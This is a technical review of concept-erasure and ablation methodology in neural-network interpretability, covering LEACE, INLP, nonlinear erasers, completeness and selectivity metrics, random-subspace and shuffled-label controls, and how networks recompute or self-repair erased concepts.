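Researchers disagree about whether to call a concept redundant just because it survives a deletion. In everyday English, something is redundant if it can be removed without loss, and a direction seems to fit that description if probes are as accurate after its deletion as before. The main objection uses the same mathematics as LEACE. If the label is exactly a linear function of the activation, v·x + c, then its covariance with the activation is Σv, and deleting the single direction Σv removes everything a linear probe can read about the label. If the concept survives the deletion of a probe's direction, that is only because the direction differed from Σv. Nothing in the probe's training favors Σv. On (y, y), for example, weights of (1, 0) predict the label as well as (½, ½).

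A probe's score can also stay the same after a deletion that destroyed information about the concept. Suppose the concept is a² + b², where a and b are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The variable a alone accounts for half of the concept's variance. After a is deleted, b alone also accounts for half, so the score is the same as before. But a and b aren't copies, because they account for different halves of the variance.

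The objection seems right about what probes can show, although the everyday usage is harmless if it describes only the probe's result. The stronger claim that the network itself could work from either of two copies is the one that matters for interpreting null results, and counting directions can't establish it.

### What smaller edits changed

Belrose and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment for part of speech, deleting it from one layer at a time. LEACE deleted 17 directions for the 18 parts of speech. INLP deleted 360 over 20 rounds, and a new probe could still predict part of speech better than chance. INLP did the most damage at the sixth layer, whereas LEACE had only mild effects before the eighth and did the most damage at the 11th. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at the 11th layer for visible words, after subtracting the damage caused by random deletions.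 INLP's peak at the sixth layer was therefore probably a side effect of deleting so many directions.

A smaller edit also makes it practical to erase a concept from every layer of a model in the same run. Belrose and colleagues call this concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE at the first layer, pass the edited activations to the next layer, fit LEACE there, and so on. The order matters because each edit changes the activations in all later layers. They measured how well several language models from 2023 predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its bits per byte from 0.69 to 1.73, while deleting random subspaces left it at 0.69.

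They take this as strong evidence that the models rely on part of speech, but some of the damage must have had another cause. In Pythia 6.9B, scrubbing raised the figure from 0.64 to 3.57. A predictor that ignores context and uses only token frequencies would score 2.66, and losing part of speech shouldn't make a model worse than that.

### Deleting the whole subspace

Jiang used INLP on the 60 small networks described earlier, whose activations have 128 numbers. INLP stopped after 100 directions even if a new probe still beat chance. Then, while the network ran, Jiang deleted all the directions INLP had found, at the earliest layer where probes were close to their best. The table gives averages over four networks for parity (chance 0.50) and permutation composition (chance 0.17). The drops are relative to accuracy above chance.

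| Task | Architecture | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy | Drop | Drop, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 96 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Parity | Mamba | 72 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.000 |
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.000 |
| Parity | LSTM | 100 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.000 |
| Parity | GRU | 100 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.024 |
| Permutation | Transformer | 96 | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.039 |
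| Permutation | Mamba | 97 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.010 |
| Permutation | Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.021 |
| Permutation | LSTM | 100 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.000 |
| Permutation | GRU | 100 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.028 |

In nine of the ten rows, the networks lost between 0.78 and 0.98 of their accuracy above chance. They lost at most 0.039 when random subspaces of the same size were removed and, according to the paper's main text, at most 0.049 when only the first probe's direction was deleted. Jiang concludes that representations that had looked inert account for most of the task performance.

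The networks clearly depend on the deleted subspaces, but whether they need the concept itself is less clear, because most of the erasures were incomplete. Of the 15 combinations of task and architecture, including those for bracket depth, only three had probe accuracy fall to chance in all four networks. The LSTMs trained on parity lost almost all of their accuracy, although a new probe could still read parity 86% of the time. By Jiang's own argument about single directions, a large drop in accuracy can't show that a network needs a concept if a probe can still read it. Mamba-2 provides the best evidence that a network needs the concept, since erasure brought probe accuracy to chance or very close to it on both tasks and the networks lost nearly all of their accuracy.

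The choice of layer also makes the large drops less surprising. In eight of the ten rows, Jiang deleted the directions at the last layer in every network. After that layer, networks of this kind usually have only a normalisation step and a linear output. If no linear probe can read parity there, a linear output can hardly read it either. The experiment is perhaps most useful as a positive control. The networks' answers are the parities themselves, so the last layer must carry parity and the output must use it. Deleting the whole subspace easily detected this dependence, which deleting a single direction mostly missed.

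Deleting 100 random directions out of 128 did not hurt the LSTMs' performance on parity. This can happen even if the networks store parity only once, because the remaining 28 dimensions preserve, on average, about √(28/128), or 47%, of the length of any single direction, and a strong enough signal keeps its sign when shrunk by that much.

The results for bracket depth come from earlier layers, where they could have been more informative, but INLP reached its limit of 100 directions in every network, and deleting that many random directions also caused drops of 0.31 to 0.64. Jiang therefore compares the architectures after 32 directions. The drop was then 0.83 in the transformers, 0.56 in the Mamba networks and 0.67 in the Mamba-2 networks, compared with less than 0.04 for random directions. The comparison is weaker for the LSTMs and GRUs because random directions did more damage there (0.28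 against 0.57 for INLP in the LSTMs, and 0.14 against 0.73 in the GRUs).

By Belrose and colleagues' theorem, removing ten directions would have been enough for the eleven possible depths, five for permutation composition and one for parity. INLP therefore had difficulty reaching chance because of which directions it removed. Repeating the experiment with LEACE would make the edits much smaller and the random comparison much easier to pass.

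The same problem affects Jiang's results for pretrained models, whose activations have 768 dimensions. Even when up to 256 directions could be removed, the probe fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. On parity, the erasure lowered performance by 0.71 for Pythia-160M and 0.89 for Mamba-130M, while removing random subspaces lowered it by at most 0.024. On bracket depth, the erasure lowered Pythia's performance by 0.92, but removing random directions also lowered it by 0.42. Jiang attributes the incomplete erasure to these wider activations holding the concept "far more redundantly". That may be true, but it can't be inferred from the number of INLP rounds.

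### A network that kept working

One of the four Mamba networks trained on parity behaved differently from all the others. After INLP removed only 23 directions, a new probe scored 0.514. Deleting those directions did not reduce the network's performance.

The erasure must have left enough information to work out the parity, because the network still gives the parity as its answer. It computes that answer from the edited activations, and by the data-processing inequality, the answer can't contain information about parity that those activations lack. A null result after a successful erasure would normally suggest that the network doesn't use the concept, but that can't be the explanation when the concept is the answer the network gives.

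The information may have survived in a nonlinear form. Jiang trained probes with a hidden layer only on unedited activations, which leaves this possibility untested. There is little room for nonlinear processing after the last layer, but normalisation divides an activation by roughly its length, which a linear probe can't measure. The new probe may also have missed a linear encoding, for instance because a few extreme activations made the averages equal, as in the example with −3. Finally, the edit in the running network may have differed from the one the probe was tested on, although Jiang used the same code for both to prevent this.

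If the deletion had been at an earlier layer, the network could also have recomputed parity from the 0s and 1s or copied it from another position. Neither is likely here, since Jiang made the deletion at the last layer.

Training a probe with a hidden layer on the edited activations would test the first explanation. One could also use the network's own output weights as a linear probe. If the difference between the weights for "odd" and "even" still separated the edited activations, that would show that the trained probe had missed a linear encoding.

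Jiang doesn't generalize from this case to all Mamba networks, because results varied widely between networks of the same kind. But the case shows that a failed linear probe and a null result can mislead even when they agree. If the concept had been an intermediate step instead of the final answer, the two results would have looked like good evidence that the network didn't use it.

### What nonlinear probes can still read

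After the 35 rounds of INLP that reduced linear probes to 49.3% on gender, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a probe with one hidden layer, which scored 85.0%. They had expected a result like this because INLP is designed to stop only linear probes. But the rest of a transformer is also nonlinear, so it may still be able to use the gender information that remains.

LEACE would fail completely on the product code. The coin flips a and b each already have zero covariance with their product, so LEACE would leave the activation unchanged. Othello-GPT stores a tile's colour in roughly this way, so using LEACE to remove "black" and "white" might leave most of its representation of the board intact.

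Among the examples where b is +1, even a linear probe can read the product from a. An erasure that works on a whole dataset can therefore fail on part of it. For instance, Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender may remain readable among nurses after INLP has removed it from a dataset of many professions. They suggest training each round's probe on a single profession, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* likewise considers a condition that must hold within each category of the main task.

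In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to erase nonlinear encodings as well. A kernel method in effect computes new features from an activation, such as products of its numbers, and applies a linear probe to them. The researchers deleted one direction in the larger space of these features, chosen to make a linear probe there fail, and trained a small network to convert the result back into an ordinary vector.

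They again used gender in GloVe vectors, where every kind of kernel probe was over 99% accurate before the erasure. Afterwards, probes that used exactly the same kernel as the erasure averaged 59% accuracy for polynomial kernels and 69% for Gaussian ones. But a polynomial probe with different settings recovered gender 98% of the time. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97% whichever kernel they had used for the erasure, including the linear one. The nonlinear erasures therefore gave no more protection than the linear one against the kind of probe that most resembles a transformer's own MLPs.

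Later methods are designed to defeat a wider range of probes. *Shielded Representations* (2023) repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves each activation towards that probe's decision boundary. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns a projection that matches the distributions of activations across the concept's values, not just their averages. It still describes the problem as largely open.

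These methods are hard to test because a nonlinear probe can fail even when the concept is still present. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) gives an example. After one edit, probes with two hidden layers performed at chance, while a kernel classifier still read the concept with about 80% accuracy. When the activations were reduced to fewer dimensions, the hidden-layer probes did about as well as the kernel classifier, which showed that they had failed earlier because they were hard to train. The paper's method repeatedly deletes the most predictive directions from a large set of nonlinear features. Its output may have a different number of dimensions from the original activation, in which case the rest of the network couldn't run on it without adjustment.

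*MANCE* (2026) adds a constraint, usable with any of these erasers, that keeps the edited activations close to those the model naturally produces. This reduces damage to other information but doesn't by itself make an erasure more complete.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers the strongest guarantee. It trains an encoder to turn an activation into a code that is independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the activation from that code and the concept's value. If the code is independent, decoding every example with the same concept value produces activations from which no probe can read the concept. However, researchers have to check that independence on a finite sample, with tests that can miss some dependence. Belrose and colleagues point out that an activation could in principle hold a concept in encrypted form, which no practical probe would detect,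 and they doubt that a general method can erase concepts without damaging other information.

Even an edit that erased all information about a concept would have effects that are hard to interpret. If the word "the" can be identified from an activation, so can the fact that it is a determiner. To remove all information about part of speech, an edit would have to make the word itself impossible to identify, and BERT would then predict visible words badly even if it had never used part of speech. A linear erasure can leave the word identifiable, so its effects are easier to attribute to the concept, but it misses any nonlinear form of the concept that the network uses.

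## Did the model miss the concept, or was it damaged in another way?

Deleting only part of a concept can make a model seem not to use the concept when it does. Deleting too much can cause the opposite error. If the deletion also removes other information and the model gets worse, a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model needed the concept. This probably happened to some extent when Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from Pythia 6.9B.

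### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose scoring the edit before interpreting its effect on the model. They score it on completeness, which is how fully it removed or changed the concept, and selectivity, which is how little it changed other properties. (This is unrelated to the selectivity of a probe or of a single unit in earlier sections.) They measure both with validation probes, which they train on unedited activations from different examples than those used to build the edit.

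Their formulas compare two sets of probabilities by total variation distance, written TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. An edit can swap the concept's value, for instance from singular to plural, or remove the concept altogether. After a perfect swap, the validation probe would give the new value a probability of 1. After a perfect removal, it would give all k values the same probability. If p is what the probe gives after the edit, then

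completeness of a swap = 1 − TV(p, all on the new value)

completeness of a removal = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] · TV(p, uniform)

For a concept with two values, the completeness of a swap is the probability the probe gives the new value. If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.8 after a removal, the distance from uniform is 0.3 and the completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

Selectivity uses a validation probe for some other property, with probabilities q before the edit and q′ after it:

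selectivity = 1 − TV(q′, q)/m

where m is the largest distance from q that is possible. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. Reliability combines the average completeness C and the average selectivity S in a harmonic mean:

reliability = 2CS/(C + S)

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its reliability as a swap is close to 0 because its completeness is.

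Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, which had to choose between two forms of a verb in sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door". The concept was whether the subject ("boy") was singular or plural, and the other property was whether the noun just before the gap ("keys") was singular or plural. The table shows each method's scores in the last layer, at the strength that made that method most reliable.

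| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear swap | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear swap | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear swap | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, but pushes the activation across their boundaries instead of only deleting their directions. The nonlinear methods change the activation until a probe with hidden layers predicts the new value. RLACE looks for a small subspace whose deletion makes linear probes fail.

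With every method, edits strong enough to change the concept thoroughly also changed the other property. The nonlinear swaps were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, while the two removal methods were the least reliable in nearly every layer.

The low scores for removal may partly reflect how completeness is measured. Suppose a removal leaves activations for which the validation probe always gives "singular" a probability of 0.95. The probe's output contains no information about the subject, yet the completeness is only 0.10. Canby and colleagues suspect a similar problem, because every subject in an English sentence has a number, so the probes were never trained on activations like the edited ones. They argue against training a new probe after the edit, since the rest of the model can't retrain either. That is a fair argument when the question is whether the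 model uses the concept, but a refitted probe would show whether the low score came from information that was still there or from the old probe's response to unfamiliar activations.

The selectivity scores are also limited because they cover only one other property, which BERT encodes weakly at that position. The validation probe for that property was 88.4% accurate, while always guessing "singular" would have been about 82% accurate. An edit could score well on selectivity and still destroy other information, such as which verb fits the sentence.

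After AlterRep edits in the last layer, BERT went from choosing the right verb form 98.6% of the time to choosing the wrong one almost every time. General damage would have left it guessing, with about 50% accuracy, so this drop is easy to attribute to the subject's number. The nonlinear swaps could lower accuracy just as much, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where they disturbed the other noun's number more. A large drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that an edit was precise.

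### Deleting the task along with the concept

INLP can delete something the model needs even if the model never used the concept, because INLP deletes whatever the probe used. Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe may put weight on the main-task feature even when the concept's own feature is enough to detect the concept.

Suppose, following their illustration, that the first number in each of the four activations from the earlier example encodes a person's profession and the second encodes gender, with the sign giving the value. A fair classifier predicts the profession from the first number alone. The gender probe with the largest margin has the direction (1, 1)/√2, so INLP deletes that direction first.

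| Activation (profession, gender) | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −3) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |

After one round of INLP, the classifier can no longer predict the profession of two of the four people. A new probe can still predict gender better than chance from the other two, so INLP runs again and deletes the only direction left. The classifier now performs at chance. Someone who didn't know how the classifier worked would conclude that it had relied on gender.

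Stopping after one round isn't safe either. The edit replaces the profession number t with (t − g)/2, where g is the gender number. Two people with the same profession, at (1, 3) and (1, −3), now have profession numbers of −1 and 2. The classifier, which was fair before the edit, now gives them different professions because of their gender.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers trained on examples with only one value of the concept, so the concept could not help predict the label. An ideal removal method would leave such a classifier's accuracy unchanged. In a synthetic task, the classifier detected number words such as "fifteen", and the concept was sentence length. INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to 50% at every level of correlation between number words and sentence length, and faster when the correlation was higher.

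They found much the same with real text. When they removed negation words from a classifier that detects contradictions, it did no better than guessing at every level of correlation except zero. When they removed the author's gender or race from two tweet classifiers, accuracy fell below 60%.

Early stopping also had the predicted effect. In the synthetic task, when the two labels agreed on 80% of examples, accuracy began to fall at about the seventh round. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

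Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing is flawed, because it would have led researchers to conclude that these classifiers used the concept. Their results show that a drop in performance after INLP isn't enough to show that a model uses a concept. But the problem comes partly from deleting a probe's direction. In the four-person example, the average activations for the two genders differ by (0, 4), so LEACE would change only the second number and leave the profession intact.

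LEACE avoids the damage in this example because profession and gender are uncorrelated among the four people. If most people of one gender had the same profession, the two averages would also differ in the first number, and LEACE would have to change it. Balancing the examples so that the concept and the task label are independent is therefore worthwhile with any eraser. When balancing isn't possible, a researcher can repeat the removal on a model known not to use the concept, as Kumar and colleagues did, and measure the damage.

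### Random directions, matched by number or by variance

The usual control is to delete a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. If this harms the model as much as deleting the concept's subspace, the harm probably comes from losing that many directions, whatever they contain. Elazar and colleagues encountered this problem with grammatical relations in BERT.

The control is a much weaker test when the deletion is small. In an activation with 768 numbers, a random direction accounts for 1/768 of the total variance on average, or 0.13%. A concept's direction can account for tens of times more, as Jiang found for most probes. Deleting it then moves the activation much further than deleting the random one, and the extra damage might come from the size of the move.

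Editing random directions of equal variance controls for the typical size of the edit. If the edit replaces the position along a direction with its average, the mean squared distance the activation moves equals the variance along that direction. For example, if the activations have variances of 9 and 1 along two uncorrelated directions, and the concept's direction has a variance of 8, a control direction with squared weights of 7/8 and 1/8 on those two also has a variance of 8, since 9 × 7/8 + 1 × 1/8 = 8. Real activations have many such mixtures, so the control directions can be chosen at random from among them.

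This control did almost no harm in Jiang's small networks. But if only a few directions have high variance, a random one may overlap with the concept's direction, and the control edit would then delete part of the concept. It therefore makes sense to check how well a probe can still detect the concept after the edit.

### Erasers fitted to shuffled labels

Another control is to repeat the whole procedure with the labels shuffled among the examples. The researcher fits the eraser to the shuffled labels and deletes what it finds. This measures the damage caused by the fitting procedure, including any tendency to pick directions that matter to the model regardless of the labels.

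The control deletes different directions depending on the eraser. Some erasers delete the difference between average activations. With shuffled labels, that difference is small and due to chance, and it tends to be larger along directions with more variance. If the variances are 9 and 1, the chance difference is typically three times as large along the first direction, which gives a direction near (3, 1)/√10 with a variance of 8.2. A direction picked at random would average 5, so shuffled labels also partly match the variance here. INLP would stop at once on shuffled labels because no probe can beat chance, so the researcher has to make it run for as many rounds as it did with the real labels.

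One could address the problem Kumar and colleagues raised by shuffling the concept labels only among examples with the same task label. This keeps the correlation between the concept and the task, which ordinary shuffling destroys, so an eraser fitted to the shuffled labels would delete task features too. If the real erasure did no more harm than this control erasure, the loss of task features could explain all of the harm.

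### Perturbations of the same size in the same place

Part of a network may be sensitive to any disturbance, whatever it removes. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) tested for this in an image classifier that combines Mamba blocks with attention blocks. They removed whole blocks, not concepts, by replacing each block's output with its average. This adds a vector Δ, the average minus the actual output, to the residual stream.

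For comparison, they added the same vector with its numbers shuffled, so that (3, 0, −4) might become (−4, 3, 0). The shuffled vector has the same length and enters at the same place, but it no longer matches what the block computed. The content effect is the accuracy with the shuffled vector minus the accuracy with the real one, so it is positive if the real vector does more harm.

The damage from removing a block can be misleading on its own. Removing one attention block lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, more than removing any other block in the smallest of the three models, so it would have ranked as the most important in a standard analysis. But the shuffled vectors lowered accuracy by 1.29 points. Across all 12 blocks in that model, the average content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016.

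Kousar and Zia included two image models without Mamba blocks as positive controls, to check that their comparison could detect a content effect. Removing a block did up to 4.2 points more harm than the shuffled vectors did in DeiT-Small, and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T.

MambaVision had less room for such differences, though, because removing one of its blocks lowered its score by only 0.34 points on average, compared with 2.10 and 1.66 in the positive controls. Relative to the damage, its content effects were about as large as Swin-T's and much smaller than DeiT-Small's. Removing all six attention blocks together lowered the score by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the separate losses. Shuffling the vectors lowered it by 7.8 points, even when the blocks in each stage of the network shared the same shuffled order, which kept their vectors aligned with one another. The blocks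 therefore did carry content, but it was detectable only when they were removed together.

Shuffling can also be harsher than the real edit, because it may put a large number where the network normally has a small one. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled vectors caused a drop of 10.1 points, while the real removal caused a drop of only 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second version that keeps every number in place and randomly flips the signs of about half of them. In MambaVision, this version gave an average content effect of −0.005 points, nearly the same as shuffling. They also averaged over ten different shuffled orders. For one Swin-T block, this reduced the estimated content effect from 1.65 points with a single order to 0.32.

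The same control could be adapted to a concept's direction. A deletion subtracts (h·w)w from the activation h. The control would subtract (h·w)v, where v is w with its numbers shuffled. Every activation then moves as far as in the real deletion, but the concept stays readable along w as long as v is nearly at right angles to w. If the two edits do equal harm, the size of the edit is enough to explain it. If the real deletion does more harm, the direction matters, though possibly because another feature lies along it.

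### Four conditions for calling a feature causal

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) turns some of these controls into a fixed rule. It examines three models trained on electrical recordings from the scalp, on five clinical tasks such as sleep staging. The concepts are 63 features that researchers calculate from such recordings by hand, such as the power in a frequency band. For each combination of model, task and feature, the study finds the layer where a linear probe reads the feature best and deletes the directions that covary with it. It calls a feature causal if all four of these conditions hold:

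1. On validation data, the probe exceeds a preset score and clearly beats probes trained on shuffled or random targets.
2. On test data, the lower end of the confidence interval for the loss in performance is above zero.
3. The loss remains significant at the 5% level after a correction for testing 63 features at once.
4. The loss is larger than the loss from deleting a random subspace.

Of the 945 combinations, 648 met all four conditions. Another 199 met the first but failed at least one of the others, so the feature was readable but didn't qualify as used. The remaining 98 failed the first condition.

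The fourth condition is weak because the loss only has to be larger than the loss from a random deletion, not significantly larger. If the real and random deletions did equal harm on average, the real one would still do more harm about half the time. The random subspace has at least as many dimensions as the deleted one, but the two are not matched for variance. The study also fits erasers to shuffled pairings and random targets, and trains a new probe after each deletion. It reports these results but does not include them in the rule.

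Some of the largest effects look more like general damage. On one task, deleting any of five features lowered the LaBraM model's macro-F1 (a score averaged over classes) from 0.700 to about 0.17. A classifier that always gave the same answer would score about that on three equally common classes. The deletions may have removed something the five features share, or broken the computation in the same way, which is at least as likely as the model needing each of the five. Many of the 63 features are strongly correlated, so comparing each one only with a random subspace can't show which of them the model uses.

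### Checking that the control did anything

A control edit that leaves the model unharmed is reassuring only if it could have caused harm. Deleting a random direction may change almost nothing because the model's activations vary so little along it. A simple check is to compare the model's output after the control edit, word for word, with its unedited output.

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, did this with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. When a request conflicted mildly with common values, such as a request for a message with an unkind premise, the model sometimes answered and sometimes asked a clarifying question. Jalal-Kamali used half of the 100 requests to compute the difference between the average activations in the two cases, and deleted this direction at all 80 layers while the model responded to the other half. Jalal-Kamali then swapped the halves and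 repeated the experiment.

| Clarifying questions per 50 requests | No edit | Fitted direction deleted | Random direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half tested | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Second half tested | 23 | 5 | 23 |

The random deletion, used as a control, barely changed how often the model asked a question, but it changed the wording of 42 of the 50 responses in one half and 44 in the other. The model always chose its most probable next token, so these changes came from the deletion rather than from random sampling.

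But a tiny disturbance can change the wording of a long response, because once one token differs, everything after it can differ too. The fitted direction changed all 50 responses in both halves. Both directions had length 1, but they weren't matched for variance. In an activation with 8,192 numbers, a random direction typically accounts for about 0.01% of the variance, and a direction that separates the two kinds of response probably accounts for much more. Jalal-Kamali therefore shows that the control had some effect, but it may still have disturbed the model much less than the fitted direction did. Drawing several random directions that each account for as much variance as the fitted one would make the comparison fairer.

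The same check helps when the real edit produces a null result. If deleting a concept's direction leaves every response identical, the deletion may have been too small to test anything. If the wording changes but the behaviour doesn't, the edit affected the output, but it's still unclear whether it removed the concept.

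## Can the rest of the network restore a deleted concept?

Even an edit that removes a concept completely and harms nothing else can give a misleading null result, because a later layer may write the concept back into the residual stream. The output may then stay the same even though the network depends on the concept.

An attention head can restore a deleted concept by copying it again from another token position. In "The man with the children waves at us", for example, it can copy the fact that the subject is singular from "man". Deleting the concept at every position prevents this, but later layers may still recompute it from the information that determines it. The word "man" is still identifiable, so a later layer can compute from it that the subject is singular.

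Linear erasers such as LEACE can leave these causes in place. Suppose an activation holds two coin flips, each coded as ±1, and their product, (a, b, ab), and the concept is the product. The flips are uncorrelated with the product, so LEACE removes only the third number and leaves (a, b, 0). No linear probe can now read the concept, but an MLP in the next layer can multiply a by b and write the product back.

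### An erased concept that came back one step later

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) erased a concept from AION-1, a 12-layer transformer trained on astronomical surveys, and it returned almost at once. They had trained a small readout on the model's final activations to predict a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light that astronomers use to estimate distance. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. R² was 0.869 when the model received only nine numbers (the galaxy's brightness in eight bands of light and a measure of the Milky Way dust in front of it) and 0.931 when it also received an image of the galaxy.

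An image shows how far a galaxy's light spreads beyond a small central aperture. To check that the model uses this spatial extent, Zhang and colleagues replaced every image with a compact blob of the same brightness. The score fell from 0.906 to 0.671 for the least extended fifth of galaxies and from 0.934 to 0.309 for the most extended fifth. The larger drop for extended galaxies suggests that the model does use extent, since a general disruption from the blobs should have lowered both scores about equally.

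They then fitted LEACE to spatial extent at the output of the first layer, applied it at every token position, and trained new probes at each later stage. As a control, they fitted another eraser to randomly shuffled values of spatial extent.

| Probe target | Where the probe reads | No edit | Spatial extent erased | Shuffled-label eraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial extent | Output of layer 1 | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.902 |
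| Spatial extent | After layer 2's attention heads | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.912 |
| Spatial extent | Final activations | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.932 |
| Redshift | Output of layer 1 | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
| Redshift | After layer 2's attention heads | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.823 |
| Redshift | Final activations | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

The attention heads of a single layer were enough to make spatial extent readable again. This is less surprising given that the first layer's attention heads raise the probe's score from 0.577 to 0.892 in the unedited model. The second layer's heads may be able to do something similar with whatever information the eraser left behind.

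The redshift scores suggest that the returning concept only partly replaced the deleted one. Zhang and colleagues describe a partial recovery, from a loss of 0.105 just after the edit to a loss of 0.054 at the end. But the loss had shrunk to 0.006 after the second layer's attention heads before growing again, so the edited model recovered nearly everything at first, then fell behind as the unedited model kept improving. The shuffled-label eraser caused a loss of only about 0.01 by the end, so most of the final loss was specific to spatial extent. But these scores come from new probes and don't measure how much worse the original readout would have done.

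It's also unclear whether the eraser had fully removed the concept. Zhang and colleagues fitted the eraser and the probes to the average activation over all 585 tokens, so LEACE's guarantee covers only that average. If one token carried +y and another −y, the average would be 0 and no probe could read y from it, but an attention head that attended mainly to one of them could easily recover y. The second layer may therefore have exposed information that was still present in individual tokens.

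Zhang and colleagues say that their measurements can't show whether the model recomputed the erased representation or formed a different one. One test would be to train a probe on the second layer's output in the unedited model and apply it, without retraining, to the edited model. If it still worked, the edited model would probably have recomputed the original encoding. If only a newly trained probe worked, the edited model would have encoded the concept differently.

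Deleting a single attention head from the first layer had little effect because the other heads in that layer already carried information about spatial extent, so the network did not have to restore it. Setting the output of Head 1 to zero changed the redshift score by less than 0.002 in every group of galaxies. Head 1 had the highest probe score for spatial extent of any single head, 0.767, but a probe on the other eleven heads together scored 0.771.

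Head 3 was the worst of the twelve heads for reading spatial extent, yet zeroing it lowered the redshift score by 0.052, most of the 0.061 that images had added. Later layers compensated for little, if any, of this loss, so we can't assume that a network will restore whatever we remove.

### Models that run the same layers again

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, mentioned in the first section, gives clearer evidence of recomputation. It uses a separate concept direction for each word at each layer. This is the direction in which a small push to the activation would most increase that word's later score, on average over 1,000 prompts. The experiments deleted the direction for a concept that the answer depended on and counted how many previously correct answers stayed correct.

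They covered three models. Ouro runs its 48 layers four times, Huginn runs a block of four layers 16 times, and Qwen3.6-27B is a standard transformer with 64 separate layers.

| Model | Where the deletion took place | Correct after deleting one direction | Correct after deleting ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | Second loop only | 42 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Huginn | Last few repetitions only | 17 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
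| Qwen3.6-27B | Layers 24 to 48 | 72% | 64% |

Deleting ten directions for randomly chosen words left 87 to 97% of answers correct across the three models, so the number of deleted directions alone doesn't explain Ouro's drop from 42 to 6.

The size of the edit might still explain some of the result. The ten deleted directions were the ones that together best reconstructed each activation, and they probably account for much more of its length than ten random directions would. They also represent whichever words were most prominent at that point, so they aren't ten copies of one concept. Deleting them may have removed the information that the third loop would have used to recover the missing concept.

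A comparison that uses only one concept avoids this problem. Deleting the concept's direction in the second loop alone left 100% of Ouro's answers correct, but deleting it in the second, third and fourth loops left only 71% correct. Deleting an unrelated word's direction never changed an answer. This is good evidence that Ouro uses the concept and that later loops can restore it.

An experiment on Huginn directly shows that a model can keep recomputing a concept from its causes. Huginn receives an encoding of the input again at each repetition. When the researchers stopped supplying it after the eighth repetition had begun, the word for the concept fell from a median rank of 11 among all the words the model could output to 2,749 within one repetition, and then to about 40,000, which is chance level. The concept had appeared to persist through all 16 repetitions because the model recomputed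 it each time.

This would explain why the timing of a deletion matters so much in Huginn. Deleting ten directions just before the output left no correct answers, while deleting ten a few repetitions earlier left 27 of 28 correct. The later repetitions could work out the answer again from the input.

Qwen's smaller change between one and ten directions doesn't establish that standard transformers restore less than looped ones. The study tested one model of each kind, and the three models also differ in size and training.

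### Direct effects, total effects and the Hydra effect

Researchers can also remove a whole component, such as an attention head or layer, and check for self-repair, in which later components make up for the loss. Measuring self-repair requires two estimates of what the component contributes.

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. Since the final residual stream is a sum of what every component has written, each component adds its own share to the logit, apart from the effect of normalisation. This share is its direct effect. The total effect of removing the component is the change in the logit when the rest of the network reruns without it. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the difference between the change in the logit and the change in the component's direct effect:

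self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit. Removing the head takes away that 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later parts of the network have made up for 60% of the loss.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured the logit of the model's original top answer.

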